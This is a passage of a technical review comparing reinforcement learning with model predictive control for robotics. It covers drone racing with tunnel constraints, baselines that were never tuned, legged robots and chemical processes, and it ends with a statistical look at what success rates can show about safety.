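A year later, a team that included two of the same researchers published the missing comparison. *MPCC++* (Krinner, Romero et al., 2024) adds an explicit limit on the drone's position to contouring control. The drone must stay inside a tunnel that is wide between the gates and narrows to fit through each one. This constraint keeps the drone away from the gate frames, so the cost function can be designed mainly for speed.

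They flew the same track with the same type of drone:

| Controller | Lap time on the real drone | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Contouring control, gates in the cost | 5.67 s | 59.3% |
| Tunnel constraint, simple model | 5.41 s | 100% |
| Tunnel constraint, model corrected with flight data | 5.38 s | 100% |
| Learned policy | 5.35 s | 85% |

With the tunnel, contouring control nearly matched the learned policy's speed and didn't crash. It did this even with the simple model, so the corrected model doesn't explain the result. Better tuning doesn't explain it either, because the version with gates in the cost had the same automatic tuning and still failed on about 40% of its attempts.

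The tunnel also prevented crashes during tuning, which took up to 600 simulated flights of three laps each. With the simple model, at least 99.5% of these flights avoided the gates in every simulator, compared with 53% to 70% when the gates were included in the cost function.

This comparison is somewhat unfair to reinforcement learning. Krinner and colleagues copied the learned policy's results from the earlier study instead of flying it again, and they list its result from the realistic simulator under a different simulator. They also chose their controller's settings in a simulator fitted to real flights on the same track, whereas the learned policy had trained on the simple model. Training the policy in the fitted simulator might have prevented some of its failures.

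The controller that flew also wasn't quite the one in the theory. Krinner and colleagues prove that their controller always has a feasible plan and never leaves the tunnel. For real flights, however, they softened the constraint so that small model errors wouldn't leave the solver without a solution. If h is the distance to the tunnel wall in metres, negative outside the tunnel, the penalty is

log(1 + exp(−100h))

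This penalty is almost zero well inside the tunnel, 10 at 10 cm outside it, and 20 at 20 cm. It is therefore close to linear, and a linear penalty can be exact. Unlike the penalty in a reward, this one applies to each point of a plan that the controller recalculates 100 times a second, so the controller can respond before the drone reaches the wall.

Krinner and colleagues concede that their method takes considerably more engineering than reinforcement learning. They had to keep the solver fast enough, deal with infeasible problems and compensate for delays. Their solver ran on a desktop computer beside the track, not on the drone.

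*Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) also concludes from earlier work that contouring control is more consistent over repeated real flights at comparable lap times. But strict constraints can still reduce speed. *LOONG* (2026), on flying small drones through clutter, keeps the drone inside a corridor of free space but enforces this only for the first part of each plan, because a sudden narrowing of the corridor could slow the drone down if the constraint covered the whole horizon. The rest of the plan is not constrained in this way, so it may lead into a dead end.

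### The same objective without learning

If reinforcement learning won because of its objective, a model-based controller with that objective should also do well. Zhao, Guan and Li (2025), in *Rethinking Reference Trajectories in Agile Drone Racing*, tried this. Their controller rewards progress towards the next gate and needs no precomputed path. It avoids the requirement for a smooth objective by sampling. At every time step it generates thousands of random variations on its current plan, simulates them all, and averages them with weights proportional to

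exp(−cost/λ)

A small λ gives nearly all the weight to the cheapest plans.

In simulation, this controller took 2% to 4% longer than the computed optimum on three tracks. On a real drone it took 6.56 s, compared with an optimum of 6.33 s. The better objective can therefore be used without reinforcement learning, though Zhao and colleagues didn't fly a learned policy for comparison.

However, sampling gives up the explicit constraints, so the controller instead penalizes plans that exceed the drone's limits. According to Reiter and colleagues, sampling methods can handle state constraints only by penalizing or discarding plans that violate them. An engineer who wants both the direct objective and a hard limit on the state still has to combine methods.

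The same experiments show why lap times should be reported with a measure of accuracy. On the real drone, contouring control recorded a lap time of 5.84 s, beating the supposed optimum. The optimum isn't a true lower limit, because it depends on the model and on how close to each gate's centre the drone has to fly. Zhao and colleagues report that the controller with the progress objective passed closer to the gates than the faster one.

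### Baselines that nobody tuned

Reinforcement learning can also look better than it is because researchers put more work into it than into the controller they compare it with. *Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde et al., 2025) examines earlier comparisons on quadrotors that follow a moving target. The baseline was a geometric controller, which uses a fixed formula to calculate thrust and torque from the errors in position and orientation. In all four learning papers that included this baseline, the researchers had optimized the learned policy for the objective but not the geometric controller. They also often gave the geometric controller no information about where the target would go next.

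Kunapuli and colleagues corrected these differences in simulation. They automatically tuned the controller's eight settings on the reward and trajectories used to train the policy, and gave both the controller and the policy the next ten target positions. The gap became much smaller. On a plain quadrotor, the average position error was 0.12 m for the learned policy and 0.16 m for the geometric controller. On a quadrotor with an arm, the geometric controller received slightly more reward.

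The remaining differences depended on the task. The learned policy recovered faster from a large initial error, while the geometric controller settled closer to the target. When the drone with an arm had 0.79 s to catch a ball, the learned policy caught 65% of the balls and the geometric controller caught 30%. With 1.99 s, both caught at least 97%.

They also optimized both controllers on a simpler model, without motor delays or thrust limits, then tested them with those effects present. The learned policy's position error was 0.86 m and the geometric controller's was 0.23 m. When training included the effects, the errors were 0.16 m and 0.18 m, respectively. So a learned policy isn't generally more tolerant of a bad model. Song and colleagues' policy coped with unfamiliar aerodynamics, but they had measured the real drone's delay and included it in training.

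This study has no state constraints and doesn't include MPC. It serves here mainly as a warning about other comparisons, since a constraint can also seem ineffective when nobody has tuned the controller that uses it.

### Walking, driving and chemical processes

For legged robots, which approach performs better depends on the disturbance. *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning Based Control for Legged Robot* (Akki and Chen, 2025) compared a learned policy with a sampling-based model predictive controller (MPC) on a simulated four-legged robot, the Unitree Go1. Akki's related thesis, *Benchmarking Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robot Locomotion*, reports that the learned policy withstood pushes better, while MPC recovered faster from stumbles. The learned policy did worse on slippery and uneven ground than on flat ground with good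 grip.

The learned policy resisted pushes by relying heavily on the torque of a single joint, whereas MPC spread the load over all the joints. Counting only falls would not reveal this difference, which matters to an engineer who needs to protect the motors. Both controllers used costs and had no explicit limits on the state, so the comparison doesn't test constraint handling.

Evidence on driving is more limited. The survey by Reiter and colleagues includes comparisons on cruise control, parking, lane changes and racing, but all four were done in simulation, so they did not test whether either controller would stay within its limits on a real road.

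Chemical engineers have compared the two approaches on batch processes, in which a reactor turns one load of material into a product. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) describes a bioprocess on which a learned policy outperformed nonlinear MPC. The policy first trained on an approximate model and then continued to learn from the process. Continuing to learn is an advantage, but a fair test would also let MPC update its model with the new data.

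Bloor and colleagues are also sceptical of the usual constrained learning methods, writing that satisfying constraints in expectation, as a CMDP does, is "typically insufficient for most engineering systems". In one alternative they describe, a learned policy chooses economical targets for the plant, and an MPC layer below it moves the plant towards those targets while keeping it within its constraints.

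### What a success rate can establish

A success rate of 100% in a few dozen attempts is weak evidence of safety. Krinner and colleagues describe their tests as ten flights of three laps each. They seem to have calculated success rates per lap, because some of their percentages, such as 96.7%, are impossible with ten flights but match 29 out of 30 laps. If every lap carries the same independent risk of a crash, 30 laps without one show with 95% confidence only that the risk is below about 9.5% per lap.

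The learned policy's reliability is just as uncertain. On the more powerful drone, it completed all 15 of its laps on the same track. A policy that fails on 15% of laps would still complete 15 in a row about 9% of the time, so this result doesn't show that the policy was safer on that drone.

Showing that either controller's risk is below one crash in 1,000 laps would take about 3,000 crash-free laps, or four and a half hours of flying. The result would apply only to that track, that drone and similar conditions, so a new gate position or an older battery could require new tests.

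Only the optimization-based controller came with a proof that could replace much of this testing, but the proof assumes a hard tunnel constraint and a solver that finds a solution in time. The controller on the real drone used a penalty instead of a hard constraint and took a single solver step per update. Its engineers could inspect each plan and detect a solver failure, which isn't possible with a network that outputs only commands. Like Song and colleagues, they still relied on test flights for evidence that the drone wouldn't hit a gate.
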